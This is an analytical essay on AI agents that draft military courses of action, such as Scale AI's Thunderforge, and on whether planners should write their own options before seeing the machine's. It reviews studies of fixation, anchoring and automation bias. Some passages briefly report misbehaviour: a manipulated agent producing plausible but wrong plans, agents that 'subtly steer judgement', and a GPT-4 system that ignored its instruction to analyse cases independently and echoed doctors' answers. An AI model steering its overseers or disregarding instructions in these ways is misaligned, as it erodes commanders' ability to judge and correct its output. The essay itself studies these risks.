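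According to the same paper, a planner types a request in ordinary language, and the planning agents pass it to a simulation, collect the results and summarise them. One of the first simulations Scale AI connected was DARPA's SAFE-SiM, which models operations from the seabed to space faster than real time. Specialist analysts normally run such models, a run can take days, and the output is hard to interpret. Scale AI says staffs in a crisis often abandon rigorous modelling before any other part of the process.

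If the agents work as described, this substantially helps a staff that brings its own plan. A logistics planner who doubts that a port can handle two divisions could test its capacity in an afternoon without waiting for a specialist. Up to that point the software is working machine-after. Other agents can then automatically start further runs with changed variables to explore alternative scenarios and courses of action. A planner who started with one idea could therefore end up with several more from the software, and any options written afterwards would be machine-first.

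Scale AI calls the result a "planning multiverse" of thousands or even hundreds of thousands of permutations, from which planners select the most effective options. A large number of permutations doesn't show that the set would pass the test of distinguishability. Ten variables with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, and all of them could be the same plan with different dates, fuel stocks and numbers of ships.

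Some of this was still planned at the start of 2026. Tadross and Jonker (2026), in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, write that agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight to test assumptions and validate courses of action. Scale AI also hopes that agents will eventually revise plans continuously from live intelligence, but says they cannot do this yet. If the staff were told to write their own options, an overnight run would give them an evening to do it.

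### What remains unsettled

Neither DIU's announcement nor Scale AI's account of its planning agents includes a rule that planners must record their own options before seeing the machine's. The two commands may have such a rule, since their procedures for a system that handles classified plans might not be public. Individual planning teams could also have adopted the practice without an order.

It is also unclear whether Thunderforge records who proposed each option. Without that record, a commander looking at four courses of action couldn't tell how many the staff had written. The software would only need to log each human option with a time stamp before displaying any others. That seems a small addition to a system that already stores plans and runs simulations on them.

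These headquarters may not need the rule for much of their routine work. Combatant commands keep standing plans for possible conflicts, and Scale AI says a theatre-level plan can take up to two years to write. Whatever the local procedure, people have already put a great deal of thought into one of those plans before an agent looks for weaknesses in it.

The rule would matter much more in a crisis. Scale AI's main complaint about standing plans is that large parts of them can become irrelevant once an enemy moves. The staff then needs new options quickly, and the software can supply them at once. Officers would have the strongest reason to skip writing their own options when they had no usable human plan to fall back on.

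### The commander "on the loop"

In its January paper, Scale AI is more explicit about the order in which it expects humans and agents to work in future. People now do most of the interpreting and planning, it writes, and software supports them. In a force built around agents, "the first pass in many of those steps flips". Agents propose what is happening and how to respond, while humans "set intent, apply judgment, and own the risk". Where those responses are courses of action, this is machine-first planning in which the commander's intent is the only human contribution beforehand. An intent normally describes the result the commander wants but not how to achieve it, so the agents would supply the first ideas about means.

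The company describes this as moving commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Colonel Ohlund of the Air Force uses the same phrases, but he describes a human in the loop as helping to create the decision. Scale AI's descriptions make that role sound more like clerical work. In its January paper, people in the loop are responsible for approving every action. Tadross and Jonker describe them as manually reviewing every data packet, and Tadross told IEEE Spectrum that they micromanage a single process.

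None of these describes a planner deciding whether to defend an island or give it up and retake it later. Freeing a commander from reading sensor data is a good idea if the software reads it reliably. Writing the first options is a different kind of work and takes far less time, so the same reasoning doesn't show that officers should stop doing it.

The change would affect staff officers more than commanders, who already choose among options that others have prepared. Scale AI expects agents to become able to perform many functions of the intelligence, operations and plans directorates and to weigh trade-offs. Officers would need to learn to supervise agents, question their output and recognise when a task exceeds what testing has shown the agents can do. The company insists that commanders will still make the final decision.

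It also acknowledges some of the dangers. The January paper warns that a manipulated agent could produce plausible but wrong courses of action, which people under time pressure might approve. It adds that a convincing explanation can hide an error, so testing should examine what an agent does and not rely on the reasons it gives. In *The Agentic Coalition*, Scale AI writes that these systems can also "subtly steer judgement" through "wrong influence", meaning recommendations that shorten deliberation or redirect attention, even when the answers are not simply wrong.

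Yet the same paper lists drafting courses of action among the "time-sensitive but reversible actions" that agents may perform in the near term. A headquarters can delete a draft, but if reading it has already steered officers' judgement, deleting it won't reverse that.

Scale AI's remedies are to test across whole workflows, continue monitoring and record operators' corrections. The record would help improve the models. It would show which parts of a machine's plan the officers changed, but not what they would have proposed without seeing it.

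### The claim of planning 36% faster

In autumn 2026 Scale AI promoted an e-book for military planners through a sponsored download page on Defense One's website. The page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, promises to "compress strategic and operational planning time by 36%" and advertises real-world results from Thunderforge at both commands.

*Media Monitor*, summarising a Breaking Defense item about the book, makes the narrower claim that independent testing by "a leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The advertising has therefore extended a result about one step to planning as a whole, and the headline also claims that staffs can test more courses of action.

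A trial of mission analysis alone would produce no courses of action to test. A staff could use the time saved to write or wargame more options later, and the 3rd Mobile Brigade's commander said something like this had happened in his brigade. A staff could equally use the time to issue orders sooner or to sleep. The 36% figure cannot show how the teams would have used it.

The saving across the whole process would also be smaller. If a division's plans cell spends 12 of its 48 planning hours on mission analysis, cutting those 12 hours by 36% saves a little over four hours, or 9% of the total. The phrase "36% faster" is also ambiguous. It could mean that teams took 36% less time, which would cut a ten-hour analysis to 6.4 hours, or that they worked at 1.36 times the speed, which would cut it to about 7.4 hours. The download page implies the first reading, but the study's measure may have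 been different.

The mention of control groups is encouraging. Comparing several teams that have a tool with several that don't would provide stronger evidence than accounts from people who used a tool and liked it. It would also be stronger than the staff-college experiment in Small Wars Journal, which used Palantir's software and had one team in each group.

But neither the download page nor *Media Monitor* names the research organisation or describes the study's design. Readers would need to know how many teams took part, whether the organisers assigned people to them at random, how experienced the planners were and whether the judges knew which teams had used AI. "Equal to or higher" quality could mean that judges found no difference in a small trial, which might easily miss a real difference. The timing may also have ended before the teams had checked the AI's output.

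The teams may not have used Thunderforge. *Media Monitor* reports the test alongside the programme but doesn't identify the tool, and Scale AI sells others, including the Donovan system that the Army War College tried. Until the study is public, the claim supports only the conclusion that some planning teams with AI finished mission analysis sooner than teams without it, and that their work was no worse by the organisers' measure. That is plausible and fits what other experiments have found about mission analysis.

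Scale AI had itself asked for better evidence a few months earlier. Its June 2026 policy brief on wargaming, *Agentic Warfare*, says that senior leaders lack "credible proof" of which tools improve planning speed, the quality of courses of action, the identification of risks and staff performance under pressure. The company may have written this before it received the 36% result, or may have thought that one trial of one step was not enough. In their introduction to the brief, Tadross and Jonker (2026) add that the Pentagon must learn where AI helps planning and where it doesn't.

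The brief proposes that every major wargame using AI should compare staffs with and without agents. It warns of automation bias and premature trust, and it includes COA development among the first uses to test. These comparisons would be a large improvement on the present evidence, but they would not show whether it matters when a staff sees the agents' options. Staffs that read those options before writing their own would be grouped with staffs that wrote their own first. Organisers could separate the two by having half of the AI-equipped staffs write their options first, then comparing how much the final options differed within each group.

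## What seeing a machine's ideas first does to people's own

Researchers have compared people who see a language model's ideas before forming their own with people who see them afterwards. The participants were writers, clinicians and civilian teams, so the results apply to military staffs only by analogy. But the experiments measured some things that the military exercises did not, including how closely people's ideas resembled the model's.

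Suppose a planner first reads a generated plan that crosses a river at the northern ford and gets the number of bridge sets wrong. A planner who could have written three more options might write only one, write three that all cross there, or adopt the generated plan with its mistake. Researchers measure these effects separately, by counting people's ideas, measuring how similar those ideas are to the example, and recording whether people accept the machine's answer. Each effect can occur without the others, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the rest.

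Fixation is psychologists' term for the tendency to produce ideas resembling an example one has just seen. The term comes from design experiments that David Jansson and Steven Smith published in 1991 as *Design Fixation*. Later research on examples has had mixed results. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Nicholas Kohn and Smith in which seeing other people's ideas during brainstorming made ideas less diverse, and another study in which early and repeated exposure to examples improved creative work.

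### Experiments that change the order

Qin and colleagues tested the effect of order by asking 60 people to think of arguments for a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half could use it only after saving at least three ideas of their own.

People who began with the model submitted an average of 3.9 ideas, compared with 5.6 for those who began alone. The evidence that starting with the model reduces the number of ideas is only suggestive, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if order made no difference. There is stronger evidence that starting with the model makes people's ideas more like the model's. On a score of shared wording, people who began with the model averaged 0.90 for overlap with its ideas, compared with 0.65 for those who began alone (p = 0.006).

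Qin and colleagues found no significant difference in idea diversity, meaning how much one person's ideas differed from each other. They measured it by converting each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the lists. Judging by the sign of their test, the people who began with the model had, if anything, more diverse ideas. A person's ideas can therefore resemble the machine's without resembling one another, because the machine may have offered several different ideas. Likewise, three options that a staff borrowed from a generator could still pass the test of distinguishability.

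The experiment's design produced part of this result. Participants who began alone already had three ideas before seeing the model's, so those three could not have borrowed its wording. They also spent about two minutes longer on the task. The other group had no time to think alone, so the groups differed both in the order of the steps and in whether they had any independent thought. Giving both groups the same time alone, one before seeing the model's ideas and the other after, would separate these two effects.

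Lower confidence may explain some of the drop in the number of ideas. People who began with the model rated their own creativity lower afterwards and felt less ownership of the result. One wrote that the model's speed made them feel "there is no point in putting in the thought, time, or work". Qin and colleagues found that people who were more confident in their creativity produced more ideas, but their confidence did not predict how closely those ideas matched the model's. This suggests that encouraging officers might increase the number of options they produce without making those options less like the machine's.

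The better order may also depend on how much time people have. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote essays from a set of documents, with a language model available early, late, throughout or not at all. When time was short, people with early or continuous access wrote the best essays, and late access helped little. With enough time, late access best preserved the quality people achieved without a model, while early and continuous access tended to lower it.

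People with late access and enough time also showed less myside bias, the habit of favouring arguments for one's own view, since they could ask the model for viewpoints they had missed. Most people with access from the start used the model to summarise or clarify documents, not to make the decision. There was still a trend towards worse essays when they had enough time. An air battle manager with three minutes per problem resembles the hurried writers, and a division plans cell with two days probably resembles those with enough time, but nobody has worked out how much planning time it would take for the effect to change.

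*Too Late to Prune* (2026) provides the best evidence for bringing a machine in early. Teams searched for ideas and later selected among them. Their submissions received an average creativity rating of 4.88 when they had an AI assistant during the search, 4.52 when they had it during selection, and 4.39 when they had none. Teams in both assisted groups asked about 14 or 15 questions each, so heavier use does not explain the difference between those groups.

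Another group had the assistant throughout. These teams asked twice as many questions and, like the Marine students, concentrated them in the early work. They performed as well as the teams that had the assistant only during the search, so also having it during selection brought no detectable benefit.

The results of *Too Late to Prune* appear to conflict with Qin and colleagues' because "late" access came at different points in the two experiments. Qin and colleagues' participants received the model after writing three ideas, while they could still add more. The late-access teams in *Too Late to Prune* received it after the search was over. A staff that sketches three options and then opens a generator during COA development follows Qin and colleagues' order. A staff that waits until COA comparison is closer to the late-access teams and probably misses most of what the software could add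 to its options.

Teams with early access in the team experiment also didn't have to read the assistant's ideas before writing their own. A team could spend ten minutes at a whiteboard before asking its first question and still be in the search stage. The result supports using a machine while people are still looking for ideas, but it doesn't show whether the people or the machine should write the first one. Creativity ratings don't measure how much a team's ideas differed.

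### Rewriting, suggesting and asking

How an AI tool responds to a person's idea may matter as much as when the person starts using it. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) randomly assigned 486 people in Britain to five groups. Each person had to think of a new use for a car part, such as a camera, a brake or a steering wheel. One group worked without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4.1. In the other three, people first wrote an idea unaided, and the same model then responded in a different way for each group.

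In the model-led condition, people entered an idea of up to ten words and the model rewrote it to be more original and useful. In suggestion mode, the model gave people three alternatives, then three ways to develop an idea further, and they did the rewriting. In question mode, it gave people a good deal of material to prompt alternatives, both facts about car sensors and analogies with other fields, then gave them questions about the alternative they chose.

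Four specialists from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas. Maier and colleagues measured diversity by how far each final idea lay from the average of the others in its group. In the three groups where people first wrote an idea unaided, the researchers also measured how each refined idea had moved relative to the average of the group's first ideas.

| Condition | Change from first to refined idea | Diversity of final ideas | Quality rating |
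|---|---|---|---|
| Question mode | +0.07 | 0.379 | 2.96 |
| Suggestion mode | −0.03 | 0.333 | 2.78 |
| Model-led | −0.09 | 0.309 | 3.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot | – | 0.378 | 2.70 |
| No AI | – | 0.343 | 2.68 |

A change of 0.09 is substantial when the group averages for final ideas range from about 0.31 to 0.38. But the measure of change compares refined ideas with the centre of the first ideas, so it would rise even if every refined idea moved away in the same direction. The comparison among final ideas does not have this problem, and question mode also scores well above the model-led condition there.

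The model-led ideas were the least diverse but received the highest ratings. A military staff could likewise end up with three plans that are better written but more alike. Question mode also improved quality over working without AI, but people rated their mental workload at 60 out of 100, compared with 41 when the model did the rewriting.

Maier and colleagues read 20 conversations from each condition to see how people used the model's contribution. In the model-led condition, 90% simply accepted the rewrite. In question mode, everyone developed the idea further. One person had proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the model mentioned that the cameras work in low light and infrared, the person turned the idea into a system for detecting threats, a use the model had not proposed.

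A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, confirmed only some of these results. Question mode again improved quality and produced more diverse ideas than a single rewrite by the model. But suggestion mode, which had narrowed ideas in the first experiment, now produced more diverse ideas than either of two model-led versions. Users of the ordinary chatbot also had more diverse ideas than people in question mode. The harm from a single rewrite is therefore the more reliable finding, while the effect of suggestions seems to depend on the task.

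Neither experiment varied whether people or the model went first. Everyone in the model-led groups wrote an idea before the model responded, but their ideas still became more alike once they let the model replace what they had written. A tool that expands a staff's sketch into a full plan could also make plans more alike if it changes the sketch's approach as well as adding detail. CADET, the Army's earlier planning tool, was built to keep the user's strategy, but a language model is not restricted this way unless its instructions say so.

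People also differ in how they use the same tool. In *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation*, Umarova, Wise and colleagues (2025) had 29 students write essays with two assistants based on GPT-3, one that completed sentences and one that asked questions. Sessions in which most new ideas came from the AI produced the fewest new ideas overall. Sessions in which student and assistant built on each other's ideas produced the most, and those in which students largely ignored the assistant's ideas produced nearly as many.

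This difference was much larger than the difference between the two assistants. One student turned an awkward sentence about road networks into research on city planning and climate change. Two others requested questions in bulk and edited them into prose, which defeated the purpose of asking questions. But the students chose how to work, so those who engaged more may have had more ideas to begin with.

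Teams may not want much help while generating ideas. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops in which 54 people considered the possible effects of an AI product. Teams used the AI less at this stage than when organising their ideas and deciding what to do. It improved their work on a companion chatbot but did little for their work on a system that allocates kidneys for transplant, a task that requires specialist knowledge. Govers and colleagues recommend that AI give hints rather than solutions early on, and only when a team is stuck. The kidney result resembles the Marine students' experience of redundant output in their own fields, and gives some reason to expect less from a general model when the staff already includes the relevant experts.

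### The range of the machine's own ideas

Fixation does less damage if the examples are varied. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas from people and language models for products that students might buy for under $50. The models' ideas scored higher on average for potential customers' intention to buy, and were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth. But they were also more alike, and the researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from three earlier studies. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's.

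As the machine's set grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, its coverage of the possible ideas rose close to that of people, which closed most of the gap. Some areas that people had explored remained hard for the machine to reach.

A commander who sees only the three top-ranked options may get little of the larger set's extra variety. The larger set would help more if someone first grouped the options by approach and took one from each group. Even then, the selection might lack an unusual plan that only a person would have thought of.

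Terwiesch and colleagues also increased variety by combining ideas from different companies' models, imposing different design constraints, and giving the model different personas (descriptions of imaginary people whose viewpoint it should adopt). In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) tested whether varied personas also help the people who read the ideas.

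Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in an experiment that writers who received story ideas from a language model wrote more creative stories, but the stories were 9–11% more similar to one another. Wan and Kalman suspected that the stories were more similar because all the ideas came from the same prompt. They created ten personas, generated 30 plots with each, and gave the plots to a new group of writers. The resulting stories were as diverse as those that people wrote without AI.

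The similarity scores for the plots help explain this. On a scale where 100 means identical, plots from one repeated prompt averaged 91, plots from the same persona 87 and plots from different personas 83. Each writer may still have stayed close to the plot they received, but the plots varied more from writer to writer. Personas can therefore keep a group's ideas varied even if they don't reduce any one person's fixation.

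To get this benefit, a staff would have to distribute its machine's options differently. If every planner reads the same three drafts, those drafts become a shared starting point, even if the machine wrote each one under a different persona. Giving each planner a different draft and pooling the results later would be closer to what Wan and Kalman tested.

Language models can also fixate on their own ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from a lack of partitioning. Partitioning is roughly the way different people draw on different stocks of knowledge. Personas restored partitioning but increased fixation, as each persona kept to its own themes. Step-by-step instructions reduced fixation by having the model produce ideas and then revise each one to be as different as possible from its first version. Using personas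 and these instructions together produced the most diverse ideas. A generator could use both methods before showing a staff any plans, though the experiment did not test plans.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Experiments on acceptance mostly use questions with a right answer, so researchers can tell justified trust from misplaced trust. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 dog X-rays. Some saw the AI's judgements alongside the image. The others had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's judgements, and could then revise it.

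The radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They rarely changed their minds after seeing its output, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a diagnosis first took no longer overall. The order made very little difference for findings that threatened the animal's life, perhaps because radiologists looked for those carefully either way.

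Recording an answer first protected the radiologists from some of the AI's errors, but it also led them to use less of its correct advice. Although the AI was more accurate than they were, those who saw its answers immediately gained only slightly in accuracy, because they also accepted more of its mistakes. This trade-off could be different where a machine is much better than the people using it. In the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, for example, the best tool's plans were viable about twice as often as people's.

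Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a similar comparison with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. The doctors worked through written cases, listing possible diagnoses, the evidence for each and the next steps. They scored 85% when they could use the AI from the start, 82% when they consulted it after answering, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who had the AI from the start scored about nine points higher than those who consulted it afterwards, and that difference was significant.

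Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors' answers influenced the AI's. In the group that answered first, doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often didn't. In a sample of these cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. Lists it produced without seeing a doctor's answers contained all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time.

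This complicates machine-after planning. A staff that writes three options and shows them to a generator may get back a fourth that resembles them, and mistake the resemblance for independent support. The staff can avoid this by giving the generator only the mission and not looking at the output until its own options are on record. It could then ask the same software to criticize those options in a separate session. Newer models may copy their users less than the GPT-4 version in this trial did, but the precaution takes almost no extra work.

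The closest military evidence on acceptance comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had ten seconds or less to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. Each cadet gave an answer, usually received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Kahn and colleagues compared the results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

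On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, including trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. They suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

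They also count 44.4% of the cadets' trials as rejections of correct advice, nearly the same as the public's 45.1%. That figure probably exaggerates distrust. It is calculated from 516 trials, close to the total number of easier trials in which cadets received AI advice, so it seems to include many where a cadet was already right and had no need to change answers.

The West Point study tests whether people accept advice when identifying a target, a question with two possible answers. The cadets did not have to invent anything, so the study provides no evidence about whether officers write fewer or less varied plans after reading a machine's. Every cadet answered before seeing the advice. Fogliato and colleagues' results suggest that the cadets might have agreed with the AI more often if they had seen its answer first, but Kahn and colleagues did not test that.

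### An illustration with six forms of manoeuvre

None of these experiments varied when a real staff developing courses of action saw a machine's options, and neither did the staff-college exercises, the War College games or the DASH experiments. They therefore provide no estimate of how often officers repeat a generator's ideas. The numbers below are invented and show only how much such an estimate could matter.

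Suppose there are exactly six forms of manoeuvre, the number in COA-GPT's instructions, and a machine proposes three options, each using a different form. A staff that hasn't seen them picks three different forms at random. Each pick has a one in two chance of being a form the machine left out, so on average the staff adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 new forms and the commander has 4.5 of the six to consider. There is a one in twenty chance that the staff picks the same three forms as the machine and adds nothing new.

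Now suppose the staff reads the machine's options first, and each of the three options it then writes has an 80% chance of repeating one of the machine's forms. On average, 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of the staff's options use a different form. Two of those options might use the same new form, so the commander has at most 3.6 forms to consider on average. If the three choices are independent, there is a 51% chance that the staff adds no new forms.

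The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that an unaided staff chooses forms at random, which may make the staff look more original than it is. Officers and language models learn from the same manuals and may favour the same forms. If a staff working alone had a 70% chance of matching the machine with each option, it would add at most 0.9 new forms on average, and writing its options before seeing the machine's would gain the commander about 0.3 of a form instead of 0.9. To find the real gain, a headquarters would need to measure how often its officers match the machine with and without seeing the machine's options.

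Counting forms is also a crude measure of variety. A generator instructed to draft one option for each form would cover all six, and by this count the staff could add nothing. But one officer's envelopment might cross at the southern ford by night while the machine's used helicopters at dawn, and a commander would have good reason to treat them as separate options.

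## The arguments for each order of work

No experiment has compared the three orders of work in a real staff, so a commander choosing among them must rely largely on argument. Each argument depends on several premises, some much better supported than others.

### Letting the machine draft first

Advocates of machine-first planning usually argue that time is short, a draft is quicker to correct than to write, and reviewers will catch whatever is wrong or missing.

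The most forceful argument about time comes from the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, which argues that when people carry out every stage of a decision, their first observations may be out of date before anyone acts on the result. The paper proposes that people supervise the decision cycle instead of working inside it, setting the intent, limits and criteria for engagement while machines do the rest.

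Whether officers have time to make their own sketch depends on the job. A brigade that takes 23 hours to produce an order could spend ten minutes on one and use less than 1% of its planning time, but an air battle manager with three minutes could not. The tool may also change how much time officers have. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues that AI could make headquarters smaller, easier to disperse and harder for an enemy to detect, but warns that a small staff may not cope with losing a section chief or a network link. If a headquarters cuts posts because its software saves time, the remaining officers may no longer have ten minutes for a sketch.

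The claim that checking a draft takes far less time than writing one from scratch is older than most of these tools. Breaking Defense's *Beyond ChatGPT* reports that analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, made this claim in 2023. They also wanted a knowledgeable person to check every plan. Their claim about time holds up well for paperwork. CADET removed most of the labour of writing a synchronisation matrix, but it started from a human sketch, so a planner could check the matrix against an existing plan.

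A plan that nobody on the staff devised takes longer to check, because the reviewer has to understand it first. Wilcox and Metcalf point out that a person will have to brief the plan and be responsible for its consequences. An officer who skims three drafts in five minutes will still have to do some of the work of understanding them when the commander asks questions.

The premise about reviewers is the weakest, because a reviewer who catches errors may still not notice that an option is missing. The 3rd Mobile Brigade's section chiefs could check a unit's name against the division's order, but no document lists the options a staff should have considered. If all three drafts propose an assault across the northern ford, a reviewer could find every line accurate and never think of a feint.

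Reviewing a generated plan may also discourage people from looking for other options. Barry and Wilcox, in a Modern War Institute article, cite a Microsoft-funded survey of 319 knowledge workers. It found that generative AI shifted their critical thinking from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to integrating the AI's answers. These people weren't military planners, but a staff officer correcting a generated plan does much the same work. A list of the forms of manoeuvre would help the reviewer see which ones no draft uses, but it would help less with finding an unusual idea that fits none of them.

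Defenders of machine-first planning can reply that a rushed staff often produces only one real option, and Brender's account of directed plans and throwaways supports this. Three checked machine drafts might give the commander more choice than that, even if they leave out a good fourth idea.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban the software, but it doesn't show that the software should go first. A staff with only one idea could write it down, then open the generator, and give the commander four options instead of three. To justify not writing the idea down first, defenders need to show either that the staff lacks time or that people who have written down an idea will cling to it. The second concern is reasonable, since the radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first rarely changed their minds.

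### Writing the staff's options first

People who want the staff to write first argue that independent human options widen the range, that reading the machine's options first would narrow the staff's own, and that the staff has time to write them. Their argument also depends on the staff making real use of the machine's options afterwards, because otherwise the commander gains nothing from the tool.

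One objection is that the human options may be poor. In DASH-3 fewer than half of the plans people made were viable, although the conditions were hard on them. But software can fix some of the faults that make a plan unviable. An officer might propose crossing at the damaged railway bridge and underestimate how many engineers are needed to repair it. A generator could correct the numbers and keep the idea. Such corrections take time, so this answer to the objection gets weaker as the deadline approaches.

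Two Finnish officers, Liikola and Blomvall (2025), doubt that human planners produce a wide range of options. In *Beyond Linear Planning*, they argue that people oversimplify complex situations and that AI agents can introduce "noninstitutionalized novel alternatives", meaning ideas from outside an organisation's habits. Their argument is conceptual, and in the product-idea experiments the models' ideas were more alike than people's. But the airman in DASH-2 who always thought of the same reconnaissance aircraft had the kind of habit they describe. If people and machines overlook different things, a commander should want options from both.

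The evidence that exposure narrows people's ideas is mixed, as Qin and colleagues' results showed. The safer claim is that officers who read three generated plans before writing three of their own will probably repeat some of what they read, which would leave the commander with fewer than six distinct options.

Planners who already have an answer may also ignore the machine's, as the specialists in Chapa and Cantu's exercises tended to do. Requiring the staff to explain each difference between its options and the machine's would help, although a tired planner could just write "considered and rejected" beside each one. A commander who suspected this could pick one generated option and have the staff wargame it anyway.

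Another argument for human-first planning is that planners benefit from doing the work themselves. An article in War on the Rocks observes that laborious staff work used to limit how quickly a staff could produce a coherent plan, which forced planners to dwell on complex issues. Wilcox and Pfaff quote Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. They infer that if planning benefits the people who do it, taking them out of its key parts will reduce that benefit.

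However, much of the manual work taught planners very little. The 3rd Mobile Brigade's captains describe staffs spending disproportionate effort on keeping timelines, matrices and orders consistent after every change. Automating that work leaves more time to think about the plan, so the argument from learning mainly supports keeping people in COA development. Planners may also learn from arguing with a machine. Noll and McConnell report that their students understood the situation better after having to prove to Claude why it was wrong. Without a comparison group, they can't show that the students learned more this way than by arguing with each other.

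### Working separately in parallel

If officers and software work separately on the same problem, the headquarters gets two sets of options, neither influenced by the other. The staff can then look for anything that appears in only one set. Agreement between the sets is weaker evidence than it looks, because officers and language models have learned from the same manuals.

The obvious objection is that the headquarters does the work twice. In the mission analysis experiment in Small Wars Journal, the pair with AI agents added only about 6% to the labour of the fourteen students. But running both teams saved no labour, so a headquarters that bought the tool to free up officers would not get that benefit. Comparing the two sets of options would take more time, which the experiment did not measure.

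Parallel work also needs a rule for when each side sees the other's options. The exchange has to come late enough to keep the options independent, but early enough to leave time to combine the best parts before the commander's briefing. A workable rule would be to reveal both sets at a fixed time during COA development, before any wargaming. The headquarters could also hide who wrote what until the staff had discussed each option. This would require putting all the options into the same format, as CADET's developers did when they disguised computer and human work for their graders.

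The software must stay independent too. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with a memory changes as it accumulates information. An agent whose memory holds the staff's options from yesterday will not give an independent view of the same problem today, so each round should begin in a fresh session.

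Liikola and Blomvall would object to having people and agents work separately at all. They want them to plan together continuously, with objectives changing as the situation does, and they regard fixed, linear procedures as a weakness against an adaptive enemy. Their approach suits the later stages of an operation, when everyone is adjusting an existing plan. It is less convincing for drafting the first options, because ten minutes of separate work would hardly interrupt a continuous process.

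### Three situations

Military planners already choose their method by the time available. The Marine Corps Association's *Planning the Battalion Attack* ranks four methods from slowest to fastest: deliberate planning with every step, a shorter rapid process, a team quickly identifying and wargaming a single option, and a commander deciding alone from experience. The best order of work for people and software also depends on the time available.

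The argument that time is short doesn't apply when a combatant command has months to write a standing plan. The staff can write its own options and run a separate machine team without delaying the plan. Its officers may still fixate on an existing document, though probably last year's plan. A generator could help if the staff gave it the mission and the current forces but withheld the old plan. Officers should do the same exercise, preferably with some who have never read the old plan.

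A crisis that leaves a day to plan is a harder case. The Army's one-third/two-thirds rule reserves two-thirds of the available time for subordinate units, so if the force moves in 24 hours, the headquarters has eight hours to plan. Ten minutes of sketching would take about 2% of those eight hours. Three planners could sketch separately while the generator runs, and then everyone could look at all the options.

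The more serious problem comes later, in wargaming. At an hour each, three human options and three machine options would take six hours to wargame, leaving the staff only two hours for everything else. The staff would have to drop several after a quick reading. Keeping at least one option from each source would stop them from discarding all the human or all the machine options because they were badly written or unfamiliar.

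Barry and Wilcox suggest a different division of work for planning cycles of 24 to 48 hours. They would let deterministic software, which always gives the same answer to the same question, do target analysis, terrain analysis and basic COA development. Determinism would make the software's calculations easier to trust, but it would not add variety, because every planner who asked the same question would get the same plan.

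The argument for machine-first planning is most persuasive when a change during battle leaves only minutes to respond. The Army has a separate method for such changes, the rapid decision-making and synchronization process. According to The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, it aims for a timely and effective solution within the commander's intent and avoids the slow work of setting criteria and comparing options. Harrell describes it as one of two methods that a division's future operations cell can use to refine the plan each day, while the plans cell uses the full process for later phases.

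Even in the rapid process, people aren't always slower than the software. Much of the analysis may be mental, and an experienced commander may think of a response before anyone has typed a request. Someone could record it in one spoken sentence, and the software could then check whether the reserve has enough fuel to carry it out. A machine-first approach makes more sense when nobody present has seen a similar problem before, as with the strange electromagnetic signal in DASH-3.

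The best time to collect the staff's own ideas for a fast battle is before it starts. From the Green Notebook argues that finding a plan's weaknesses and identifying options beforehand saves time during execution. If officers have written several branch plans, a tool could find the closest one when the enemy moves and update its timings. The decision would still take only minutes and would draw on an idea that officers had days to think about.

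### Inexpensive ways to protect the first draft

RealClearWire's *Stimulating Creativity in Human Machine Teams* (2026) observes that common prompting techniques don't necessarily include a "forcing function" that makes users contribute their own ideas. A user can give a model a task with almost no creative input and let it produce the whole result. A headquarters can, with little effort, require its staff to contribute ideas.

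The simplest way is a ten-minute written sketch before anyone opens the tool, in which each planner would draw an arrow or two on a map and add two sentences about how the plan works. Qin and colleagues' experiment and the radiology study used similar steps, and writing first did not increase the radiologists' overall time. The 3rd Mobile Brigade's planners developed their concepts by hand but did not do a timed individual sketch, and no military exercise appears to have reported trying one.

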